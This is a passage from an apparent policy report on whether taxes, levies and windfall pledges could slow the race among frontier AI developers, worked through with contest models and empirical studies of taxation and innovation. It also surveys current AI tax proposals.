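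David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, said that nobody should pretend the companies' motives were altruistic. He argued that if they thought superintelligence was too dangerous, they could agree among themselves not to build it. He added that safety rules written with the help of large developers could keep out start-ups that can't afford to comply. Axios reported that Sacks later dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of its own regulator.

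Sacks's proposal is a poor test of sincerity if Doctorow is right about the law. Companies that truly feared superintelligence might still refuse to sign an agreement that could put them in court. They might instead ask the government for a common rule, which companies that only wanted to save money on training would also request.

Downes reports that Anthropic responds to the suggestion that it stop by arguing that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads but would not create the wider discussion that is missing. In response to the charge about motives, Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put “prudence over profit” and has long argued for regulation despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

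Some of the evidence favours Amodei. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down unsettled some of the developers' start-up customers. Such talk therefore carried at least a small commercial risk. A company that merely wanted cheaper training would also have little reason to invite outside evaluators into its laboratories. But neither point rules out mixed motives. Evaluators cost a small competitor proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for postponing its share listing, but 정 notes that the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

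If the sceptics are right that companies would earn more in a slower industry, those companies should welcome a rule that slows all of them, and a government that wanted to impose one would have their support. The rule would still need to specify what developers do with the extra time, because a company that slowed down to save money could keep the savings without doing any more safety research.

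It would also have to deal with China. Trump has said that only China would welcome a slowdown, and Doctorow puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. If American developers stopped improving their models while Chinese developers continued, their customers would have an equally good free alternative within about four months, and the profits from existing models would start to disappear. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between half and three quarters of that lead.

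## Whether taxing the prize would slow the race

A tax on AI profits reduces the value of winning the race, but it can also reduce how much money a developer loses if it doesn't win. Companies normally pay tax on their income minus their costs, so a government that takes half of a developer's winnings may also cover half of what the developer spent trying to win. If the two effects are equal, the tax raises money without slowing any developer down.

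A standard contest model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, makes the effects easy to compare. Several developers spend money on a race, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends 20 of a total of 60 has a one-in-three chance. The winner gets a commercial prize, V, and non-monetary rewards, W, measured by what the developer would pay for them. Losers get nothing. The figures below were calculated for this report using invented numbers.

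Each developer keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to what it can expect to win. If n identical developers compete, each one spends

spending = (n − 1)(V + W)/n²

With three developers, a commercial prize of 90 and no other rewards, each developer spends 20. If one developer raised its spending to 21, its chance of winning would rise from 33.3 to 34.4 percent, but that increase would be worth slightly less than the extra 1 it spent.

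Together the three developers spend 60 to win a prize of 90. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that contestants in Tullock's model spend the same fraction of the prize whatever its size, as long as costs rise in proportion to effort. Halving the prize therefore halves the spending. The next table shows what each developer spends under three versions of a 50 percent tax.

| | Money only (V = 90, W = 0) | Money and other rewards (V = 90, W = 90) |
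|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 40 |
| Tax on winnings, no deductions | 10 | 30 |
| Only the winner can deduct its costs | 13.8 | 41.5 |
| Everyone can deduct, with full loss offset | 20 | 60 |

When developers want only money, a 50 percent tax without deductions cuts the prize from 90 to 45 and spending from 20 to 10. A deductible tax with a full loss offset lets winners subtract their costs before paying and gives losers the same relief, through a refund or against other profits. Each dollar of winnings is worth 50 cents after tax, but each dollar of research also costs only 50 cents, so developers have no reason to change what they spend. *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) works out the conditions under which taxes on competing firms leave their effort unchanged.

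The developers would be equally well off under the two taxes. Without any tax, each can expect to win 30 and spend 20, for a profit of 10. Either tax cuts that profit to 5. But the tax without deductions raises 45 for the government, while the tax with deductions raises only 15, because the government covers half of the 60 that the developers spend racing each other.

If developers value power or prestige as much as the money, W is also 90, and a tax without deductions lowers each developer's spending from 40 to 30, a cut of 25 percent. In general, the percentage cut equals the tax rate multiplied by money's share of the prize. If money is half of the prize, the 2023 proposal's rates of 20 and 80 percent would reduce spending by 10 and 40 percent. Even a 100 percent tax would leave each developer spending 20.

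The deductible tax speeds up the race. It halves the commercial prize and the cost of research but doesn't reduce the power or prestige of winning, which developers can now pursue at half the cost. Each developer raises its spending from 40 to 60, paying 30 itself while the government covers the rest. The government collects 45 from the winner and gives 90 in total relief, for a net loss of 45.

A smaller prize can also cut spending by more than it cuts speed. *Success functions in large contests* analyses another model, in which many contestants compete and costs rise with the square of effort. In that model, halving the prize halves effort but cuts spending by three quarters. Something similar could happen in AI if chips were so scarce that each extra bit of speed cost more than the last.

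### Who can use their losses

Governments seldom send a refund to a company that has lost money. They usually let it subtract the loss from its other profits, either in the same year or in later years. A start-up that loses the race may have neither kind of profit, so it would get relief only if it won, as in the table's third row.

This partial relief is still enough to offset the tax's effect on spending when developers also want other rewards. With W at 90, each developer spends 41.5, slightly more than with no tax.

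The rule also favours companies with other profits. Suppose one of the three developers belongs to a large, profitable company, the other two are start-ups, and all three want only money. The large company can deduct its research costs whether it wins or loses. It spends 22.5 and each start-up spends 10.4. Total spending falls from 60 to about 43, but the large company's chance of winning rises from 33 to 52 percent.

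Alphabet and Meta can deduct AI losses from their advertising profits. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, has no comparable business whose profits could offset its losses. A profit tax with ordinary rules for losses could therefore affect who wins the race more than it slows it. A government could treat the companies equally by refunding the tax value of losses to all of them or by letting none of them deduct losses, but only the second option would slow a race driven by profit.

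### Teams that must break even

The contest above assumes that developers can spend whatever they think winning is worth. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, even a team that cares only about winning has to break even. With a tax rate of t and no deductions, the team invests

x = (1 − t)a/c − b

As before, a is the team's highest possible chance of success, b measures the difficulty of the research, and c is the cost of a unit of investment. With the same numbers as earlier, a 50 percent tax has these effects:

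| | Team that wants to win | Team that wants profit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment without tax | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Investment with tax | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Chance of building AGI without tax | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of building AGI with tax | 50% | 29% |

The team that wants to win was already spending everything it could expect to earn, so it has no profit to absorb the tax. It cuts its investment by two thirds, a slightly larger fraction than the team that wants profit cuts. At a tax rate of 75 percent, both teams give up.

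A tax can slow even mission-driven developers if their investors insist on breaking even. In the three-developer example, suppose each developer values winning at 180, half of it money. Each would like to spend 40 but can raise only 30, a third of the commercial prize. A 50 percent tax without deductions lowers that limit to 15, so spending falls by half even though the tax applies to only half of the prize's value to them. A deductible tax with full loss offset leaves the limit at 30, because it halves the investors' losses along with their winnings. The limit applies unless a developer's backer, such as a government or a billionaire, is willing to lose money.

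Naudé and Dimitri would also vary the rate with how dangerous the AGI is:

t = 1 − f

Under the proposed tax, the government would score an AGI's friendliness from 0 to 1. A developer whose AGI scored 0.9 would pay 10 percent, and one whose AGI scored 0.2 would pay 80 percent. The paper compares a very high rate to nationalisation and suggests combining the tax with a government-led coalition that would buy and guide the development of a friendly AGI.

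The sliding rate is a sensible way to reward care if officials can measure friendliness before anything goes wrong. But the tax is due only after someone has built AGI, and if the most unfriendly kind escaped human control, there might be nobody left to collect or pay it. The teams in the model also choose only how much to invest, not how safe to make their AGI, so the model shows that the tax would discourage investment but not that it would improve safety.

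### Taxing everyone or taxing the leader

Developing AI faster costs companies more money and increases the danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would leave every laboratory with nothing. The model doesn't include a tax, but its payoff formula can be used to work out the effect of one.

Suppose the government takes half of each laboratory's total worth, including its ordinary business and any prize. The tax halves both what a laboratory can gain by hurrying and what it can lose, so the speed that gives the highest payoff stays the same. The laboratories still use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 75 percent. The deductible tax failed in the contest for the same reason, since it reduced the cost of racing as much as the reward.

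Suppose the tax applies only to what the leader gains by winning and takes two thirds of it. The prize then falls from three times the value of an ordinary business to an amount equal to that value. A laboratory will delay another month if doing so reduces the danger by 4.5 percent, whereas it previously required 8.25 percent. Capability research falls from 50 to 8.4 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 48.7 percent.

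This is a large improvement, although the risk is still about eight times as high as under a common rule.

Taxing laboratories' ordinary business but missing the prize would be dangerous. If a tax took two thirds of the value of every laboratory's ordinary business, the prize would rise from half to three quarters of everything at stake. By Gan's figures, laboratories would then use 95 percent of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 percent. A government could make this mistake if it taxed today's AI sales while developers expected the winner to move its profits abroad or become too powerful to tax.

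The result for an equal tax also assumes that everything at stake can be taxed. If it cannot, the tax's effect depends on whether developers care more about surviving or about power. The people who run a laboratory presumably want to survive, and a tax does not reduce the value of survival. Suppose they value it as much as the laboratory's ordinary business. An equal 50 percent tax then lowers the reduction in danger they require from 5.75 to 4.5 percent a month, so they slow down. If the winner instead gets untaxed power worth as much as one ordinary business, the same tax raises the requirement from 9.3 to 10.1 percent, which strengthens the incentive to hurry.

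### A promise to give the winnings away

Companies could also agree in advance to give up part of the prize. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits to benefit humanity. The amount would depend on how a firm's annual profit compared with the output of the whole world economy:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the firm gives away |
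|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives four reasons for AI firms to pledge a share of any extremely large profits: to help people who lose their jobs to AI, to limit inequality, to keep society stable and to encourage companies to develop AI for the common good. Slowing a race isn't one of them, although the report suggests that sharing the money internationally might make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI. The pledge is also meant to ensure that firms always have a reason to earn more and can still compete with firms that haven't signed. These conditions make it easier to accept but limit how much it could slow anyone down.

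In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It would give away $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. In the simple contest, a prize 10 percent smaller would cut spending by 10 percent, or by 5 percent if money were only half of the prize. A firm whose profit equaled 1 percent of world output would give away less than 1 percent of that profit.

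The low expected cost was part of the appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits would give up about $650 million in 2010 dollars, after discounting for the long wait. That was only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. They argued that American company law would allow such a promise because it looked cheap when the firm made it. They compared it to share options, which cost a company little when it grants them but can later be worth billions.

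A promise to give away some future profits would cost developers more now than before. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion are already paying for very large future profits, so such a promise could lower the share price immediately.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They prefer the clause partly because supporters need to persuade only a few firms rather than a political majority, and because firms could share the money across borders more easily than most tax systems do. They also worry that firms would escape their obligations through contractual loopholes or clever accounting, and a firm that owed $488 billion a year could hire many lawyers to help it do so.

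### Why rivals might sign

Even a selfish firm could gain from such a promise if all its rivals made the same one. In the three-developer contest, suppose the winner must split half of the 90 equally among all three, including itself. Each gets 15 whatever happens, and they compete only for the other 45. Each spends 10 instead of 20, and its expected profit rises from 10 to 20.

A consolation payment can slow the race only if developers receive it whether or not they hurry. Naudé and Dimitri find that offering a second prize for an advanced but not dominant AI leads teams to invest more to win it.

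Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analyse a clause in which the winner donates part of its prize. They use the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. When everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is

s = Δ/e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, on a scale where complete safety sets a team back by 1. The enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's win would be compared with a disaster. If Δ is larger than e, the leader has a large enough lead to be completely safe.

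Now every firm promises to donate a share, τ, of the prize. Firms may not value the recipients as much as themselves, so d measures how bad it is for them when the money goes to those causes, again compared with a disaster. The clause reduces the enmity to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Enmity falls because winner and loser both see the same causes receive the donated money, so less depends on who wins. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these results, where 1 is the value of winning and keeping the whole prize without a disaster:

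| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader gives away nearly two thirds of the prize and still more than doubles its payoff, because it no longer risks losing everything. Giving away 10 percent, which is close to what the firm described by O'Keefe and colleagues would give away in 2060, barely improves safety. To slow a dangerous race, a clause would have to require much more than the original one.

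Bova and colleagues find that firms become more willing to sign the clause as the race becomes more dangerous. With many rivals, a firm may sign even if it would rather have a competitor win than have the money go to the chosen causes. Firms would also rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. The main exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe without the clause and so gains nothing from it.

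In Bova and colleagues' version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. No firm that joins has to make the sacrifice alone, but a single refusal keeps the clause from binding anyone. That is a serious difficulty when the competitors include American and Chinese companies. Bova and colleagues also assume that firms believe each other's promises, though a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that should enforce them.

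### Who chooses where the money goes

The assumption that everyone values the donations equally, whoever wins, may also be wrong. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks argues that in practice the winning company's managers would decide where the money went. A chief executive who could direct trillions of dollars to favoured political causes would have a new reason to win, and rivals who disliked those causes would be more motivated to stop the company from winning.

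Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company and the prize is again 90. Without a clause, the executive's share is worth 9. If the company gives away half of the prize, that share falls to 4.5, but the executive may gain control of the other 45. If directing a dollar to a favourite cause is worth 10 cents to the executive, the two effects cancel out. If it is worth 50 cents, winning is worth 27 to the executive instead of 9.

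Larks also points out that rich executives often own shares in competing companies through investment funds, so they gain a little when a rival succeeds. A clause that sent the profits to the rival's favourite causes would remove that gain.

This is a good objection to a clause that leaves managers in charge, but it is much weaker against one with independent recipients. In a longer report, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) would give the money to a distributor that is a separate party to the contract. Larks suggests that companies agree on the exact recipients beforehand, and thinks the incentive to race would fall considerably if they all chose the same ones. A company could still set up a nominally independent trust and fill it with the chief executive's friends.

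Investors would lose money no matter who chose the recipients. The shareholders in the example own 90 percent of the company, and their part of the prize falls from 81 to 40.5. A clause could therefore make an executive more eager to win while making it harder to pay for the attempt. The lost funding might matter more for a company that needed investors to cover huge computing bills.

### When less money means less safety

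Funding also pays for safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are more than the critical number at which firms begin to race at an expected loss.

A tax that took resources from a small number of firms would therefore delay AGI but could make disaster more likely. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

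The critical number of developers depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, and people disagree widely about both. An industry with half a dozen frontier developers could be above or below that number.

Gan reaches a more favourable conclusion about a smaller prize than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do because of different assumptions about how safety improves. In Gan's calculations, half of the normal progress in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest comes from a fixed 5 percent share of computing power. Gan also assumes that a smaller prize doesn't reduce a laboratory's computing power, so every month of delay makes AI safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms become safer only by spending more on safety. A tax therefore looks good if safety researchers mainly need time, but worse if they mainly need money and chips.

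Taking money from the eventual winner may do less harm than taking it from developers now, but the two are hard to separate because investors who expect a smaller prize will provide less money today. A government could reduce the damage by spending the tax revenue on safety research, as the 2023 proposal suggested. It could also pay for a public AI project that put safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could improve overall outcomes, and UChicago Harris reports that it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

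### Taxes that would slow the race

An ordinary corporate tax is poorly suited to slowing a race. Companies can deduct most of their research spending, so the tax lowers both the cost of racing and the value of winning. It also reduces the value of the leader's profits and everyone else's by the same percentage. The tax could still slow start-ups that never earn enough to use their deductions, but that would help their larger rivals. If developers also want power or prestige and have backers who can afford losses, a higher rate might speed them up.

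A tax with a high threshold would do more to slow the race, because it would fall mostly on the extra profit that goes to the leader. The threshold would need to be above what a developer could earn in second or third place, and the rate would need to be far higher than in the original Windfall Clause. The government would also have to refuse deductions for capability research, or developers could again pass part of its cost to taxpayers.

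A tax on the prize could allow deductions for safety research, to answer the concern that poorer firms would neglect it. But developers would then have a strong incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research, and the two overlap. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

Governments could also tax racing itself, for instance by charging developers for the computing power they use to train models. In the three-developer contest, a 50 percent levy on spending reduces what each developer buys from 20 to 13.3 if they want only money, from 40 to 26.7 if half of the prize is power or prestige, and from 30 to 20 if they have to break even. The reduction is a third in every case because the levy makes speed more expensive whatever a developer hopes to gain from it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance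 in the Age of AI*, assess taxes on computing power among other ways to raise revenue as AI changes the economy. To slow a race, the levy would have to cover training, not only the computing power that serves customers. It would also have to exempt safety research, or developers with little money might cut that first.

A levy on computing power takes effect immediately, but a tax on the winner depends on a promise to collect it later. If developers think there is an even chance that a 50 percent tax without deductions will still exist when somebody wins, they will treat it as a 25 percent tax. In the contest for money alone, each would then spend 15 instead of 10.

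## How research responds to taxes, and what current proposals would do

No government has taxed AI profits to slow a race. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how inventors and companies in other fields responded when research became less profitable. They usually did less research, but some only moved it elsewhere. This difference matters for AI safety because a model can do as much harm if its developer is based abroad.

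### Patents and state taxes

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) traced inventors who had patented in the United States since 1920 and compared their output with the taxes in the states where they lived. A state might change its taxes because its economy was already changing, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only changes in federal tax, which no single state controls.

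When the share of profit that companies in a state kept after tax fell by 1 percent, inventors who worked for companies each produced about 0.49 percent fewer patents, and about 1 percent fewer inventors lived in the state. Roughly two thirds of the state's loss of patents therefore came from inventors moving, and other states may have gained those patents.

Only the 0.49 helps to predict a slowdown everywhere. The federal tax on profits is 21 percent, so a company keeps 79 cents of each dollar before state taxes. Applying the estimate to higher rates gives these results:

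| Tax on company profits | Company keeps from each dollar | Patents per company inventor (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 79 cents | 100 |
| 30% | 70 cents | 94 |
| 50% | 50 cents | 80 |
| 80% | 20 cents | 51 |

The last row is little better than a guess, because an 80 percent rate is far above ordinary corporate tax rates. Still, the estimate suggests that a heavy profit tax would substantially reduce research without ending it.

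In theory, full deductions cancel a tax's effect on research, but Akcigit and colleagues say real taxes might still reduce it because companies can't deduct everything that goes into an invention, and those that struggle to borrow fund research from after-tax profits. The average patent received about as many citations as before, so there is no sign that inventors used a slower pace to do better work.

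*Do Corporate Taxes Hinder Innovation?* (Mukherjee, Singh and Žaldokas, 2015) examines changes in US state corporate taxes between 1990 and 2006. States raised these taxes 32 times, by an average of about one percentage point, and cut them 51 times. The most convincing test compares companies in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which share a local economy but not a tax rate. Two years after a rise, the average company that faced it had filed about one fewer patent than its neighbour. Companies also spent less on research and launched fewer new products after tax rises.

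The overall drop was 5 percent, according to a summary of the published version by the researchers' university, HKUST (2017). That is surprisingly large, because a tax rise of one percentage point reduces a company's after-tax profit by only a little over 1 percent. Inventors changing jobs could explain part of the drop, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that tax rises led inventors to leave their employers. If an inventor left for a neighbouring company across the border, one company would lose a patent and the other would gain it, so the gap between them would grow by two patents although the total hadn't changed.

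Tax cuts brought no matching gain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a company can lose its inventors quickly but needs much longer to rebuild a team. A temporary tax might therefore slow an AI developer even after the tax ended, unless the people who left went straight to a rival.

### Bigger markets, more drugs

A tax on the prize reduces what a successful invention will earn, and the drug industry offers a good test of how companies respond when potential earnings change. As the baby boomers aged, the American market shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for drugs taken by the middle-aged. Drug companies did not cause this change, so Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, could use it to measure how companies respond to a larger market. When population and income changes raised a drug category's potential market by 1 percent, about 4 percent more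 new non-generic drugs appeared. Actual sales also seem to have risen by about 4 percent, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response. They estimate that a market 1 percent larger brings only 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, halving the expected market would reduce the number of new drugs by only 15 percent, compared with 50 percent on Acemoglu and Linn's figures. A tax that took half the revenue from a new drug would presumably have about the same effect as halving the market, so its effect is hard to predict even in a well-studied industry.

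Some of this response may be research moving between fields. A company that expects fewer young customers can develop heart drugs instead of acne treatments, and its total research might hardly change. A tax that led investors to fund new medicines instead of new AI models would still slow the AI race, even if total research stayed the same.

Acemoglu and Linn also concluded that drug companies respond to market changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead. AI developers might likewise react to a future tax long before they owed anything, if they believed it would come.

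### Who becomes an inventor

Taxes on personal income may have little effect on who goes into research. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to the tax returns of 1.2 million American inventors. The best-paid 1 percent each earned more than $1.6 million a year and together received over 22 percent of all inventors' income. A model built to fit these facts predicts that cutting top tax rates would add very little to innovation. Many people never consider becoming inventors, whatever the tax rate, often because they did not grow up around any. The most successful inventors would still choose the career because they would earn a great deal even after tax. People who can't tell in advance whether they will succeed have little reason to worry about taxes on a very high income they will probably never earn.

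Bell and colleagues predict this effect rather than observe it, and their prediction covers only the choice of career. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors do patent less when personal taxes rise, by about 0.8 percent for each 1 percent fall in the share of income they keep. Bell and colleagues also leave out what employers do, which matters more in AI. A tax might lead a company to buy half as many chips even if none of its researchers left the field.

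### From patents to frontier models

These studies average over thousands of inventors and companies, while frontier AI depends on a handful of developers with enormous fixed costs, so their response to a tax could come in jumps. Suppose a new model costs $50 billion and investors expect it to bring in $80 billion. A 30 percent tax on that income, without deductions, leaves $56 billion, and the project goes ahead. A 40 percent tax leaves $48 billion, and nobody funds it. With only half a dozen developers, a few such decisions would determine the overall response, whereas across thousands of companies they would average out to a gradual change.

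AI developers depend on outside money, which probably makes them more sensitive to taxes than an established drug company that can pay for research from its existing sales. But taxes may act slowly compared with the pace of AI development. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, patenting took up to two years to fall, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

None of the studies measures racing. A company that does 20 percent less research may still be going faster than it would if its rivals were not hurrying. The studies are therefore good evidence that money affects the amount of research, but they provide little evidence of how much of the hurry comes from competition.

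### What people want to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A higher tax on profits would therefore cost them nothing today. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, which helps them pay for the AI race.

Many recent proposals would tax something other than profit, such as sales, computing power or ownership. Few are close to becoming law. In June, Roll Call judged that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors in September (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden outlined his plan in the summer and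 released its text in October, still as a draft (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Three House members introduced a bill in August, which *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes along with several rival ideas.

Proposals from companies and campaigners are vaguer, as Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) points out. One of the more specific is in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, from Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies how to share the gains from AI. In the table, a token is a small piece of data, such as a word, that a model reads or produces.

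| Who proposed it | What they would tax | Rate | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales | 50%, once, paid in shares | Public dividends, social programmes and power to stop harmful AI |
| Mark Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Not reported | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits |
| Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee | The value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever raises more | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Creating jobs |
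| Ron Wyden | Data-centre operators, who would also lose tax breaks | Not in the announcement | Help for workers |
| Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly by their data centres' energy use | Not reported | Investment in workers |
| Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California | Data that large AI companies process | "A fraction of a cent" per unit | A public wealth fund |
| Bill Gates | Tokens and robots | Not reported | Replacing lost income tax and no longer favouring machines over people |
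| OpenAI | Capital gains, corporate income or automated labour | None suggested | Social programmes |
| Dario Amodei | AI companies or capital gains | None suggested | Income support if AI displaces many workers |
| Windfall Trust | Profits of the largest multinationals | 25% minimum, as an example | Protecting governments' revenue |

Nine of these ten proposals aim only to raise money or to share the gains and costs of AI more fairly. Sanders also wants the public to have the power to block particular developments, but none of the ten proposals states slowing the race as an aim. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer, because they include systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms a tax might correct.

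Many economists would rather not tax AI specifically. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, prefer heavier taxes on all income from capital, and Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favours taxes on consumption. Brookings' *Future tax policy* distinguishes taxes on the services people buy from taxes on productive investment. Economists who want AI to make the country richer favour a tax that does not discourage investment, but such a tax would not slow a race.

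### What the proposals would do to speed

The House bill would probably have a small effect. If all of Anthropic's sales counted, a 3 percent tax would have cost it $489 million in the first half of 2026, about 5 percent of its spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic would owe the tax even without a profit, but could pass some of it on to customers. The tax also falls on selling AI rather than training it, which makes research a slightly more attractive use of the same chips. Because the rate rises with unemployment, the tax would slow AI development more if AI quickly put many people out of work.

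Steyer's version would be easier to avoid. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a policy group, told Bloomberg Government that people can multiply, divide and rearrange tokens in endless ways. A developer that packed more text into each token would owe less tax for the same work.

Wyden's plan is closer to a tax on racing, since it would make computing power more expensive. The tax breaks he would end include bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. A profitable company that bought $10 billion of chips and had to spread the deduction evenly over five years would lose the equivalent of about $290 million, if it discounted future money at 8 percent a year. That would add roughly 3 percent to the cost of the chips. Losing research credits and paying the new excise tax would raise costs further. Ending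 bonus depreciation would matter less to a developer without profits, which has little immediate use for the deduction.

Sanders's bill is much bigger. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values the public's half of the companies at about $7 trillion. The fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which fits Sanders's promise of about $1,000 a person. But it could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged to Roll Call that many AI firms make no profit. Politicians who had promised everyone $1,000 a year would have a strong reason to want those firms to become profitable soon.

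For the remaining private owners, the bill resembles the equal tax on everything a laboratory is worth, which left speed unchanged in Gan's model.

The votes that come with the shares could matter far more. A fund that owned half of all three laboratories in Gan's model would get half of the prize whoever won it, so it would gain nothing when one laboratory overtook another. If it controlled their decisions and cared only about the value of its shares, it would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. But the president would choose the fund's seven board members, with Senate confirmation, and the members might also want to beat China, whose laboratories the fund would not own.

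### Paying for safety through the tax system

The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, want developers to compete on safety. They argue that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because the laboratories keep the rewards while everyone shares the worst risks. They doubt that the United States will adopt ordinary safety rules, which politicians see as holding back only American companies. They instead propose a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier version of the proposal, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, included escalating penalties for developers that did not comply.

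A tax credit for safety research can improve safety without slowing any developer down. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on capability and $100 million on safety, and the government then pays half the cost of safety research. The developer could double its safety work to $200 million at no extra cost. It would still spend $10 billion on capability, 50 times the safety total, and its capability work would move just as fast.

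Like a deduction for safety research, a credit would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Mukherjee and colleagues mention earlier evidence that firms have described ordinary costs as research to claim existing credits. A company that owes no tax would get nothing from a credit unless the government paid it in cash. The threat to take back tax benefits would also be weak against a company that had not yet used any. The proposal is a promising way to correct the neglect of safety, which is one part of racing, but it is not designed to slow AI development.

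### Where the race would go

A developer that faces a high tax in one country can move its profits, its research or both. Moving profits is mostly paperwork, since a company can sell the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary to use them. Its researchers and chips stay where they are, the government collects little tax, and the race doesn't slow. Windfall Trust cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. An international agreement sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, but it will not apply to American ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that tax rises reduced patents more in states that made it harder to shift profits, so a profit tax seems unlikely to have much effect unless governments close these routes.

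Moving people between countries is harder than between states. Akcigit and colleagues cite earlier research on star inventors, which found that when the share of income inventors kept fell by 1 percent, the number of foreign inventors in a country fell by about 1 percent and the number of domestic inventors by only 0.03 percent. Higher taxes on researchers' pay would therefore mainly hurt laboratories that recruit abroad.

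A tax can help foreign rivals even if nobody relocates. In the three-developer contest from the previous section, each developer spent 20 to compete for a purely monetary prize of 90. The next table shows what happens when a 50 percent tax without deductions applies to only some of them.

| | Each taxed developer spends | Each untaxed developer spends | Total | Chance that an untaxed developer wins |
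|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody taxed | – | 20 | 60 | 100% |
| All three taxed | 10 | – | 30 | 0% |
| Two taxed | 7.2 | 21.6 | 36 | 60% |
| One taxed | 0 | 22.5 | 45 | 100% |

With one developer abroad, the tax still cuts total spending from 60 to 36, almost as much as it would if it covered everyone. But the foreign developer's chance of winning rises from 33 to 60 percent. If one of the two taxed developers then moves abroad, the remaining taxed developer drops out.

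If the race is dangerous because of all the research that developers do, a national tax helps in every row. If the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, the tax makes things slightly worse, because the fastest developer now spends a little more. This gives some support to objections like Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, which warns that taxing computing power would weaken American competitiveness. A laboratory funded by a foreign government would be the hardest rival for a tax to influence, since it might have no profits to tax and no investors to discourage.

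### Are there enough places to go?

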